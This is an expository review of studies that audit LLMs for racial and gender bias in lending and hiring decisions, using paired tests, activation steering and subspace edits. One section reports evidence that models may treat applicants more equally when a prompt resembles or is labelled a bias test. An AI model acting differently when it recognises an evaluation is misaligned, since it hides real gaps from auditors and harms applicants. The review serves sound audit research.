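To predict decisions from an internal measure, an auditor should take the measure while the model processes the same files, names and prompt it will use for the decisions, at a position that feeds into the answer. The measured attribute should be one the decision depends on, such as perceived ability to repay in a loan decision. Averaging over many names and wordings makes the score more reliable. To check the prediction across models, the auditor also needs enough models whose decision gaps differ by more than sampling noise.

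With access to a model's weights, the auditor can calculate g for each file and multiply it by the shift the name causes. This accounts for sensitivity, which association scores and probes leave out. The approximation can still fail if the shift is large, so the auditor should compare the predicted changes in margin with the actual changes on some of the files.

An internal measure adds less to a paired test the closer it comes to the decision. When an auditor runs both versions of a file to calculate Δh, the model also produces both answers, so the auditor can measure the change in margin directly instead of approximating it. The calculation can still help locate the effect within the model, but the auditor doesn't need it to find out whether an effect exists.

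Predicting a model's decisions from its internal associations would be most useful for prompts that nobody has tested. An auditor would then have to measure the association in one kind of text and predict decisions in another, but Orgad and Belinkov found that the correlation almost disappeared when they changed the text.

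## Whether changing a representation shows that the model uses it

Correlations between associations and decisions can't show that one causes the other, so some researchers change the activations instead. Two studies did this for race. Nguyen and Tan found that names had a large effect on decisions, and they traced much of it to one part of the activations. Tripathy and Buckmann found that names had no effect on average, but that steering the activations could reverse the model's decisions.

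### A gap traced to part of the activations

Nguyen and Tan asked two small chat models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, to accept or reject invented university and job applicants. Each admissions profile included a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White people, a grade average, and the number of student clubs and of strong recommendation letters. In one sample, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names.

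The researchers measured bias by comparing the four decisions on each profile, one per race, counting an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0. Their BiasScore is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile where one decision differs from the other three counts as 43.3, and an even split counts as 50. Gemma scored 13.54 in admissions, so race changed the decision for between 27% and 31% of profiles. In the mortgage test of a larger Gemma model, the name changed 1.5% of decisions.

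The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for a subspace of the model's activations that represents race. In Gemma, swapping the best subspace between two applicants' files gave the same answer as swapping the names in 85% of admissions cases and 84% of hiring cases. A swap with no effect would match about 50% of the time. The best results for LLaMA were 72% to 74%. Gemma's subspace worked best at the end of the prompt, just over halfway through the layers. It used 500 of the activation's 2,048 dimensions, so it may well contain information other than race.

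Next, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. If the model was using those values to treat applicants differently, this should shrink the gap.

| Model and task | BiasScore before | BiasScore after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | +1.1 |
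| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | −12.5 |

For Gemma, the score fell by 57.5% in admissions and 37.9% in hiring. This is good evidence that the model was using the information, because removing an existing difference made its decisions more equal. The edit failed badly for LLaMA in hiring, where the share of Asian applicants hired fell from 83% to 20% and the share of White applicants hired rose from 50% to 85%.

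The acceptance rates matter because a model that rejects everyone has a perfect BiasScore of 0. Gemma rejected everyone when the researchers deleted a random 500-dimensional subspace from its activations instead of the race subspace. In hiring, it also did so when they told it that ignoring race was very important. A plainer instruction not to discriminate raised its hiring BiasScore from 8.55 to 20.34.

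Nguyen and Tan chose prompts that produced racial differences, so their results show that an internal test can trace such differences, but not how often a model with a strong representation of race produces them.

### Poor transfer to other prompts

To see whether a subspace found with one prompt would work with others, Nguyen and Tan applied Gemma's admissions subspace to three new settings.

In hiring, deleting the race subspace cut the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 with little change in the acceptance rate. Deleting a random subspace in the same setting cut the score to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race.

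When the researchers presented the admissions profile as a bulleted list, averaging over the old subspace lowered the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, averaging lowered the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83, but replacing the entire activation with an average lowered it almost as much, to 5.05. Transfer sometimes worked in only one direction. A subspace found with bulleted lists reduced bias in ordinary sentences from 10.94 to 6.44. None of LLaMA's subspaces usefully reduced bias in a new setting.

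An auditor who found a race subspace with one prompt would have to check it again after even a small change, such as a different layout for the application.

### A second case of agreement

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also found bias in models' decisions and reduced it by changing their activations. They had five open models set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. With race stated in the file, all five set higher rates for Black applicants on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Adding a vector for race to the activations reduced the average difference by about a third across models and prompts, and by up to 70% in the best cases.

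This is weaker evidence that the model uses the representation than the averaging experiment. For each model and prompt, the researchers tried 21 strengths, including zero, and kept the one that left the smallest gap, so the edit was very unlikely to increase the reported gap. They also added the vector to only one group's applications. Suppose a model sets a rate of 5.2% for Black applicants and 5.0% for White applicants. Any vector that raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points will close the gap when added only to White applicants' applications, even if it represents general caution rather than race. Nguyen and Tan avoided this problem by applying the same edit to every application.

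### A mortgage model that ignored names until pushed

Tripathy and Buckmann started with a larger Gemma model that passed the paired test, approving 27.27% of files with White names and 27.13% of files with Black names. The average difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions of a file grew to about 1,200 just before the last layer, then dropped to about 8 at the last layer.

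The researchers interpret this pattern as suppression, in which the model keeps a strong racial signal, learns to disregard it, and flattens it at the end as a last safeguard. The final drop may instead result from the rescaling that transformers apply to their activations after the last layer. If the last measurement came after that step, every difference would shrink, including those the model needs for its decision.

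The steering experiment used 100 of the pairs. Before steering, the model approved 32 of the White-name applications and 31 of the Black-name ones. Each test added the average difference, multiplied by a number from 5 to 40, at a single layer. With a multiplier of 40, steering in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all 32 White-name approvals into denials, while steering in early or late layers had little effect.

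The sample is small but adequate for such a large effect. If all 32 decisions had flipped, the true rate would very likely be above 91%. It is less adequate for comparing layers and strengths, because every combination was tested on the same 32 files, which contained at most 15 different names.

The other results complicate the picture:

- Steering had much less effect in the other three combinations of group, original decision and direction. Moving denied Black-name applications towards the White average, for example, produced few approvals.
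- In Qwen2.5-14B, which also passed the paired test, the asymmetry was reversed. Steering worked best on Black-name applications, and in later layers.
- Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable reversals. At the layers where steering affected it, the model put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers, so it was no longer doing the task properly.
- Sparse autoencoders found no feature for race in Gemma, so the researchers could not confirm by that route that the vector represented race.

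### How large the push was

The average difference at a given layer is how much changing the name shifts the activation at the end of the prompt, so adding it once roughly imitates a name swap at that point. The paired test had already shown that swapping names had almost no effect. All the reversals came from adding at least five times the difference, and the researchers tested no multiple between 0 and 5.

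One could object that an average understates what a single name does. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that when individual differences point in different directions, they partly cancel, which leaves an average shorter than the typical difference. But the shift along the average direction doesn't shrink in this way. If Δᵢ is the difference for pair i and μ is the average difference, then

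average shift along μ = (1/N) × Σ (Δᵢ · μ)/‖μ‖ = (μ · μ)/‖μ‖ = ‖μ‖

A name swap moves a file's representation by the length of μ on average, and steering at 40 moves it 40 times as far along the same line. Individual names may move it much more or less than the average, and reporting that spread would show whether a name swap ever moves it as far as steering at 5 does.

It also helps to compare the size of the push with the size of the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses steering strength as a share of the activation's length, because a fixed strength can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. In the mortgage model, μ was about 1% as large as the activation, so multiples of 5 to 40 are pushes of about 5% to 40% of the activation's length. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that people usually choose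 the strength by ad hoc tuning, and that too strong a push can degrade a model's performance.

A large push can still be informative if the effect grows steadily with the size of the push. Suppose 40 copies flip every White-name approval, the effect is proportional to the number of copies, and the approved files are evenly spread in how close they are to denial. One copy would then flip a fortieth of the 409 White-name approvals in the full test, or about 10, creating a gap of 0.7 percentage points. This is at the upper edge of the paired test's 95% interval (about −0.5 to 0.7), so on these assumptions the steering result is just compatible with a small real effect that the paired test missed. But the effect may instead appear only at high strengths, which can't be ruled out without tests at strengths below 5.

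### Controls of unequal size

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann steered with vectors from same-race pairs of names (two White names or two Black names), which flipped far fewer decisions. But these vectors were much shorter than the race vector, and they report no test with the lengths matched. If a control vector is a fifth as long as the race vector, 40 copies of it push the model only as hard as 8 copies of the race vector. The weaker effect could come from the smaller push, the different direction, or both.

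The way the control vectors were built may have made them almost certain to be short. If the two White names in each pair are in random order, the differences between them average out towards zero. A short control vector shows that White and Black names differ consistently inside the model, but not what an equally large change in another direction would have done.

The same problem affects a test in which the researchers took the average difference from late layers and added it at layer 24. Ten copies of the vector from layer 46 flipped every decision. The researchers take this as evidence that the late-layer difference carries information relevant to decisions rather than just noise. But the late-layer vectors are longer. If the vector from layer 46 were ten times as long as layer 24's own vector, ten copies would be about as long as the entire activation at layer 24. Adding a vector that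 long could flip decisions whatever it represented.

### What a one-directional effect rules out

Reversing the vector gives a control that does match in size, since μ and −μ are equally long. If large pushes broke the model and made it deny everyone, both vectors should turn approvals into denials. In Gemma, moving approved White-name files towards the Black average did turn approvals into denials, but moving approved Black-name files in the opposite direction had much less effect. This is evidence against a breakdown that occurs regardless of direction.

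A one-directional effect doesn't show that the vector supplied information about race. Adding any vector that lowers the margin between "approve" and "deny" will turn some approvals into denials, while subtracting it will make those approvals more secure. An arbitrary vector can therefore produce the same kind of effect if it influences the margin.

The lack of new approvals is also hard to interpret. Suppose approved files have a margin of 1 and denied files a margin of −4. A push that lowers the margin by 2 flips every approval, but the opposite push only raises the denied files to −2, and they stay denied. The model would look asymmetric even though it responded equally in both directions. Comparing the changes in margin, instead of counting reversals, would show whether the model's response was actually asymmetric.

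Qwen's opposite pattern makes it harder to argue that the models learned and then suppressed the same historical prejudice. Perhaps the two models learned different associations. Or the average difference between names may include incidental features, such as how common or how long the names are, that affect each model's decision differently.

Llama's failure shows that steering can disrupt a model badly enough to make its answers meaningless. The researchers' set-up allowed only two answers, so a disrupted model would still appear to approve or deny. They were right to check how much probability the model assigned to the permitted answers, and they report no comparable breakdown in Gemma.

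### Problems that remain at natural sizes

Keeping the change small is not enough to make it natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which a single copy of an average difference flips a decision for the wrong reason. In terms of loans, suppose activations have four entries:

Approved files: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)

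Denied files: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

Part of the network adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two, and responds only if the result is positive. For these four files the results are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so it never responds. The difference between the group averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first denied file gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the result becomes 0.5. The previously unused part now responds, and the file is approved. The experimenter would conclude that the difference vector contains what makes a file approvable, although no real file is approved this way.

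In real models, Grant and colleagues found that edits made with average differences, sparse autoencoders and alignment search all moved activations away from their usual range. They consider some of these shifts harmless, because a change that has no effect on later layers can't alter the conclusion. They advise researchers to report how far their edits depart from natural activations and to test the edits in several contexts.

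Alignment search can also mislead, because it learns which part to swap by trying to change the answer. Suppose a name moves an activation by (1, 0), but the margin depends only on the second entry. Swapping the whole activation leaves the margin unchanged. Swapping only the part along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) moves the activation by (0.5, 0.5), so the margin rises by 0.5, even though the name by itself never alters the second entry. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) described this kind of illusion, in which a swap combines a direction that varies but has no effect with a dormant one that has an effect but hardly varies.

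The problem appears to be common. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared changes along learned directions with swaps of the whole activation on tasks involving grammar, sentiment and facts. Inside six small models, the learned direction changed the output more than the whole activation did at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect but swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, though most of these effects were small. Just before the output, training the direction to match the natural effect rather than to produce a larger one removed most of the excess.

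Nguyen and Tan used the kind of training that produces this excess. Their score partly guards against it, because it also included pairs in which swapping the names left the answer unchanged, so a subspace that flipped every answer would have scored about 50%. But the score counts only answers, so it doesn't measure whether changing the subspace moved the margin further than actually changing the name would.

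One of the paper's comparisons suggests a problem of this kind. In admissions, averaging the race subspace cut Gemma's BiasScore from 13.54 to 5.75, but averaging the entire activation, which includes that subspace, cut it only to 11.94. Perhaps later layers retrieve the name again from earlier in the prompt, so the information at this point is not essential. Averaging the subspace still makes decisions more equal, but it is less certain that names normally affect decisions through it.

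### Present and potential use

The paired test is evidence about what a model uses now, while steering with 40 copies of a vector is evidence about what it could use under other conditions. Much of the disagreement about the mortgage study comes from confusing the two.

The paired test is better evidence about the model's present use, because the steering experiment did not include a change as small as a real change of name. The study does not show that the model was discriminating against Black applicants under the original prompt.

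Potential use is a matter of degree, because someone could train almost any model to discriminate. It matters more to a lender when the necessary change is small and ordinary. Adding 40 copies of a vector to a mortgage system would have to be deliberate, and Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that anyone with a model's weights already has more direct ways to change its behaviour. Tripathy and Buckmann brought out racial gaps through prompt changes or light retraining. Those gaps are more relevant to lenders, since companies do rewrite prompts and retrain models.

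The steering result could still serve as a warning if models that respond strongly to a race vector also develop racial gaps more easily after ordinary changes. Tripathy and Buckmann leave that question to future research. For now, a strong response to steering is a reason to test a model under more conditions, but it doesn't measure how likely the model is to discriminate.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

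A better experiment would begin by swapping whole activations between the two versions of each file. If the two names have the same number of tokens, swapping every position at one layer has the same effect as changing the name. Swapping only the last position shows how much of that effect passes through the point where the researchers steer. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of every learned direction next to the effect of this swap. If swapping the whole activation has no effect but a learned direction does, they advise against concluding that the model uses that direction.

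The researchers would next add the race vector at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 times its original length, for example, and record the change in margin each time. They would also measure how much real files vary in the vector's direction, so that they know when the addition moves a file's representation outside the natural range.

They would then repeat every step with control vectors of the same length. Random vectors would be weak controls because, in a space of 3,840 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to whatever the decision depends on. Better controls would come from other real differences, such as those between two counties or between two fixed sets of White names. If the race vector's effect were no different from those of 19 such controls, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of lowering margins the most.

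| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| One copy of the race vector lowers margins, and matched controls don't | Race has a small effect on decisions already |
| Only large pushes work, and the race vector works better than matched controls | The model could use race, but ordinary files don't trigger it |
| The race vector and matched controls work equally well | Large pushes change decisions regardless of what they represent |

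These results would still not show whether steering predicts anything that happens to applicants. To test that, researchers could record how strongly each of many models responds to its race vector, publish the ranking, and then run paired tests after routine changes to the prompts and models. They would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. They should also check whether steering improves on a forecast based only on each model's original decision gap, because a lender can measure that gap without examining the model's internal representations.

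## Whether a clean paired test holds in real use

A decision gap describes how a model treats particular files under a particular prompt. Employers write their own prompts, with details about the company and the job that a researcher's test may leave out. Karvonen and Marks found that adding such details could turn a clean result into a gap of more than 10 percentage points.

### Company details and selective hiring

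The researchers began with tests that models had passed in earlier research. In one, a model read an IT worker's real résumé and decided whether to interview the candidate. The model saw each of 111 résumés under Black and White, male and female names, one version at a time. The prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on equal opportunity.

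To make the test more realistic, the researchers added a company's name and text from its careers page, and for some companies the job's location. In some versions they also told the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates. The table shows interview rates for White and Black names, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the rates after they edited the models' activations.

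| Model | Simple prompt (White / Black) | With Meta's details (White / Black) | With Meta's details, after editing (White / Black) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95.0% / 95.4% | 78.5% / 80.7% | 79.5% / 79.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86.0% / 85.3% | 48.3% / 58.6% | 66.9% / 67.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 92.5% / 93.0% | 81.2% / 85.1% | 86.5% / 86.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85.9% / 87.9% | 33.9% / 45.5% | 33.2% / 32.7% |

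Mistral's gap with Meta's details averaged about 12 points and reached 15 under one of the four instructions. Three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) had average gaps of 7 to 9 points. All of these gaps favoured Black candidates. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller.

The commercial models' gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted Meta's careers-page language about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have prompted the models to favour minorities. Details about General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

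Part of the change may come from the lower interview rates. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a name can change few decisions, so a simple test with a 90% acceptance rate isn't very sensitive. But this doesn't fully explain Mistral's result. With Meta's details, Mistral's two rates differ by about 0.30 when converted to z-scores, as in Neumark's correction. At the simple prompt's acceptance rate, that difference would be a gap of about 6 points, but the measured gap was only 2.

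The gaps also depended on combinations of details. When commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, their average gaps with Meta's details were 4 points or less. Adding the top-10% instruction raised those gaps to between 5 and 8 points. An employer who tested only the first prompt and then added the instruction to be more selective would have underestimated the gaps.

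Not all realistic prompts produce gaps this large. When Gao and colleagues used real job postings, none of the 14 models they tested favoured Black names by much more than 3 points.

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether a college could have the same effect as a name. They removed the names and added a line about membership in an alumni network. Some versions named Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others named Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. With Meta's details, all four open models favoured the candidates linked to Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points on average. The colleges may differ in prestige or in what they suggest about a candidate's interests, so race may not explain the whole gap.

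### What the written reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor in the decisions. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning at length, changed its decision when the name changed. They found no acknowledgement of the candidate's race or gender in its reasoning.

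One of these résumés described about 20 years of IT work in the military. When the applicant was named Tamika Williams, Claude called the skills transferable and recommended an interview. When the name was Todd Baker, Claude rejected the candidate, partly for lacking recent experience at a technology company. A recruiter who read only one of these explanations would probably find it reasonable.

Models' explanations can be more revealing when race or gender is signalled more directly. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a program that looks for biases nobody has specified in advance. A language model reads 30 sample files and suggests features that might affect decisions. The program then writes versions of each file with and without a feature, and compares the decisions using McNemar's test. In résumés from Karvonen and Marks's dataset, it found gaps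 of about 3 to 5 points in favour of Black and female candidates, though the seven models rarely or never gave race or gender as a reason. But the researchers excluded the result for one way of signalling race because six of the seven models mentioned race too often. They counted even a statement that race was "not a factor" as a mention.

### How well the edit worked

Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps with affine editing. They learned the race direction from scenarios that signalled race with names, but the edit also worked on the college test. It kept the average gap below 2.5 points in every setting they report. Because they applied the same edit to all candidates, this is good evidence that information along the edited directions contributed to the gaps.

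The gaps varied between instructions, which the averages don't show. After the edit, Mistral's race gap ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White candidates under one instruction to 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates under another, and these partly cancelled out in the average. The largest gap under a single instruction was 5.4 points in favour of women, in Gemma-3 12B. Each figure comes from only about 220 pairs. If 10% of the pairs split, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way, so some of this variation is probably noise.

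The edit also made Gemma-3 12B less selective, raising its interview rates from 48% for White names and 59% for Black names to 67% for both. Removing a preference for one group would not by itself raise both groups' rates so far, so the edit must have affected something else. This model also lost 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge, while the other three lost about 1 point or less. An employer that used such an edit would have to check the quality of the model's decisions as well as the gap between groups.

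### Rating, ranking and dividing money

The format of a test can change its result even when the applicants stay the same. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education, with names signalling race and gender. The models did three tasks:

- rate one request from 1 to 5
- rank two to five requests by priority
- divide $10,000 among two to five requests

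When rating applicants, the models slightly favoured minority applicants. Black applicants scored 0.09 points higher than White applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 higher and Asian applicants 0.05 higher. When ranking applicants, the models placed Asian applicants 0.067 positions lower than White applicants, or about one place in every 15 lists. Hispanic applicants ranked 0.044 positions lower, though this could be due to chance, and there was no clear difference between Black and White applicants.

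Asian applicants therefore did slightly better in one format and slightly worse in the other. But the models always rated requests alone and ranked them in groups, so the change could come from ranking instead of rating or from seeing applicants side by side.

In the third task, Lukk presented the groups in two ways. In the transparent version, the requests differed only in the names, and the typical model gave everyone the same amount in every set that varied race. In the disguised version, the requests also described different situations, and the typical model divided the money equally only 2% of the time. The average gap between White applicants and each other group rose from $36 to $121.

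Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognised a bias test and given a socially acceptable answer. The prompts may have resembled bias tests in the training data. Or the models may have correctly given equal amounts to people with equal needs. Lukk argues that, whichever explanation holds, transparent tests understate the gaps the same models would produce in use.

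The comparison between $36 and $121 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the gaps and ignored their direction. Random differences cancel out in an ordinary average, but not in this one. If a model has no true gap and its estimate has a normally distributed error, then

average size of the estimated gap = √(2/π) × standard error ≈ 0.8 × standard error

A standard error of $150 would produce an average gap of about $120 even without bias. Equal splits remove almost all of this noise from the transparent version. In the disguised version, Lukk gave each group the same mix of situations, which reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. A placebo condition, with different situations but names from only one group, would have shown how much of the $121 was noise.

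### A test in hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included this kind of placebo in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, which tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models released in 2026 or shortly before, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most requests used 12 profiles from each field and the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time.

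The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four group differences (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants against White ones, and women against men). None showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. Black applicants' ratings were higher than White applicants' by 0.047 points in hiring, about half the advantage in Lukk's study, and by 0.045 points in lending. These results are consistent with a small preference for Black applicants in ratings, but they are too weak to establish one.

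Vohra and Ravikiran also ran equivalence tests with Lukk's results as margins. In all three fields, they ruled out a rating advantage for Black applicants as large as Lukk's 0.09 points. For rankings, they set the margin at 0.067 positions and could rule out a gap that large only in hiring, after adding 600 more sets of candidates. Their ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage.

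Even the hiring result doesn't quite contradict Lukk. The equivalence test compared Black and White applicants, but Lukk found the 0.067-position penalty for Asian applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran also let models give tied ranks, which Lukk did not. When they ran Lukk's original requests on their five models, both effects were in the same direction as in Lukk's study, but neither was statistically significant.

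The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their race or gender. The first candidate listed gained an average of 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data can't establish which effect is actually larger.

### Recognising a bias test

If a model treats applicants more equally when it recognises an input as a bias test, a clean result may not hold for real applicants.

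Vohra and Ravikiran measured recognition by showing each model one of its earlier prompts and asking what the prompt was for. They compared four kinds of ranking prompt.

| Candidates in the prompt | Models gave everyone the same rank | Models called it a bias test in their own words | Models chose "bias test" from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
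| Same profile, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different profiles, names from different races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different profiles, names from one race | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models gave tied ranks both in the test of racial bias in the first row and when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties can't be specific to race. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that the models noticed a test of racial bias and hid a preference. They may have recognised a test in both cases, or they may have ranked equal candidates equally, as the prompt allowed. This experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because every set with identical profiles was also easy to recognise as a test.

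The last column shows how much the measurement depends on wording. When "bias test" was on the list, models chose it for 74% of the sets that contained no racial contrast. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in general measures of test recognition. A question that worked well for one model could do little better than chance on another. Model rankings also changed depending on which model had written the examples of ordinary use.

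One way to separate the explanations is to keep the task the same but tell the model that it is a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this in a task about donations. Adding a sentence that described the prompt as an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all the models tested. Being told about a test can therefore change a model's answers, but this result doesn't establish that models often recognise hiring tests unaided, or that they would respond to them in the same way. An auditor could add the same sentence to Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised sets and see whether any gap shrinks.

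Prompts that resemble tests may also change a model's answers even when the model doesn't recognize the test. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, measured the probabilities that six open models assign to "he", "she" and "they" for a person with a physical trait, such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it gave an instruction. On average, the probabilities moved by about half the maximum possible amount. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

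Gao and Kreiss point out that a model could respond differently to bias tests without identifying them as tests. If bias tests in its training text tend to come with more neutral language than ordinary writing does, the model will reproduce that difference. Whether the model recognizes a test or only reproduces this pattern, an employer may get a cleaner result from an obvious test than from real use. The remedy may differ, however, because removing phrases typical of bias tests might be enough if the model is responding to wording, but not if it infers the test's purpose from the whole situation.

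Test recognition is a less likely explanation when a model is given one application at a time, as in most of the hiring audits, because nothing in the prompt shows that a second version exists. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to describe the purpose of single-applicant prompts in their own words, none called them bias tests. The instructions against discrimination in Karvonen and Marks's prompts may have hinted at a bias test, but they appeared in both the simple and the realistic versions, so they can't explain the difference.

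### Forced choices

Chen and Xiao (2026) show in *Beyond the Name* how a rule against ties can create an apparent bias. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney, without names and with English as the only language. They then added short passages on community work and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. They made 30 such versions of each résumé and one with a neutral passage, then tested nine open models on the resulting 620 résumés.

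When models had to choose one of two résumés, the results implied that minority candidates were selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates, far below the four-fifths threshold. In a direct contest, the minority candidate would win 28% of the time and the Anglo candidate 72%. But the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with a neutral extra passage to those with any of the five cultural passages, including the Anglo one. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine rated at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the low ratio disappeared.

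Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious, which is fair if the aim is to find out whether a model considers minority candidates less qualified. But an employer with one interview slot has to break ties, and a model that consistently broke them against one group would harm real applicants. The audit should therefore allow ties only if the employer's system does, and should show each pair in both orders.

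Even without names, models identified the intended group from the same résumés 75.7% of the time. They were always right when the passage was explicit, but with the faintest clues, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% depending on the model. An audit that used only obvious clues would have made the models look equally accurate.

This information had little effect on scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100. The yes-or-no decisions are less reassuring, because most models shortlisted everyone and so could not have shown a gap. As with Karvonen and Marks's simple prompt, a more selective job might have given a different result.

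### Designing a better paired test

An audit should start with the exact prompt the employer will use, including company details, and with the share of applicants the employer expects to accept. If the employer plans to interview one applicant in ten, a test in which the model accepts nine in ten reveals little. The auditor should also vary the parts of the prompt that staff are likely to change, such as the job description or the instruction on how selective to be, and report the gap for each version.

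Testing several answer formats helps catch results that depend on a single format. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran two question-based fairness tests on 13 models in 22 formats. The formats differed only in how they labelled the answers and whether the model answered before or after explaining. For a typical model and topic, format accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in scores, depending on the measure. Some scores changed sign between formats, and the models' rankings changed greatly. The questions were about stereotypes and group differences, so decisions on applications may be more stable. For deployment, the format the employer uses should count most, and the other formats show how fragile the result is.

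If the system compares applicants side by side, the auditor should disguise the pairs by giving them different qualifications. The test then loses the main advantage of pairing, which is that both files are the same. Each name group must therefore appear equally often with every profile and in every position across the whole test.

A mistake in a test's design can look like discrimination. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions for some of the profiles, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. The researchers then found that their schedule had given the Black names weaker profiles. When they compared the same profiles, the effect of the new wording fell to about 0.01 points. Gao and Kreiss suggest another way to disguise a test, borrowed from psychology, in which researchers mix in filler items unrelated to the question under study.

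In a placebo pair, both names come from the same group. The auditor compares the decisions for the two names, as Tripathy and Buckmann did for internal differences, to see how large a gap appears when the group stays the same. If the placebo gaps are about as large as the gap between races, the audit has not found racial bias. Disguised tests need placebos most, because differences between profiles add noise.

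A paired test can also make the opposite error and miss real bias. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted four gaps of known size in their triage rankings. They estimated the 0.50 gap at 0.48 and the 0.25 gap at 0.19. Their estimates for the 0.10 and 0.05 gaps were close to the true values but could not be distinguished from zero. Their study and Lukk's disagree about gaps of these two smaller sizes, so the check supports their null result only for larger gaps.

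An auditor can also plant a bias in the model to test whether the chosen files reveal it. The underwriting instructions that Tripathy and Buckmann found could serve this purpose, since they don't mention race but made Gemma approve far fewer Black-name files. An audit that missed that gap would not be ready for use. But the planted bias should not be too easy to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) trained clinical models to have race or gender biases and found that how much auditing tools revealed depended on other properties of the trained model. For gender, the tools revealed less in models that had kept more of their original quality as chatbots.

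### Whether internals add a warning

Representation audits would be more useful if they could show which models with clean results on simple prompts will develop gaps under realistic ones. To test this, Karvonen and Marks used sparse autoencoders to find the features that most influenced models' yes-or-no answers to the simple prompts. Models with more race and gender features near the top of this ranking seemed to have larger gaps under the realistic prompts. But Karvonen and Marks warn that the pattern may have come from selective choices, because they had few models and many ways of doing the analysis. They also could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

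Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) make a more direct comparison in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*. They tested models on simulated court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. In each task, they removed from the text explicit signs of a trait such as gender, set the model's activation to a neutral point along the trait's direction, and then moved it either way. They scaled these moves to the range the model showed on ordinary text, which avoids pushes as extreme as those in the mortgage study. With this method, they often found that decisions depended on a protected trait when a standard paired test showed little bias.

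Cyberey and colleagues checked one of these warnings, in credit scoring, by running a different paired test that used names to signal the trait, and it found the bias, as the internal audit had. The audit had correctly shown that the first test was inadequate, but an auditor who had tried several signals from the start could have found the problem without access to activations. A warning like this is most valuable when it leads to a paired test that nobody had thought to run.

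Arcuschin and colleagues' program can also suggest such tests, and it needs only the files and the model's answers. Besides race and gender biases, it found that one model favoured candidates with better Spanish in the hiring task. Sparse autoencoders might have revealed this preference too, but the program directly measured its effect on decisions. However, the program tests only features that a language model proposes after reading the sample files.

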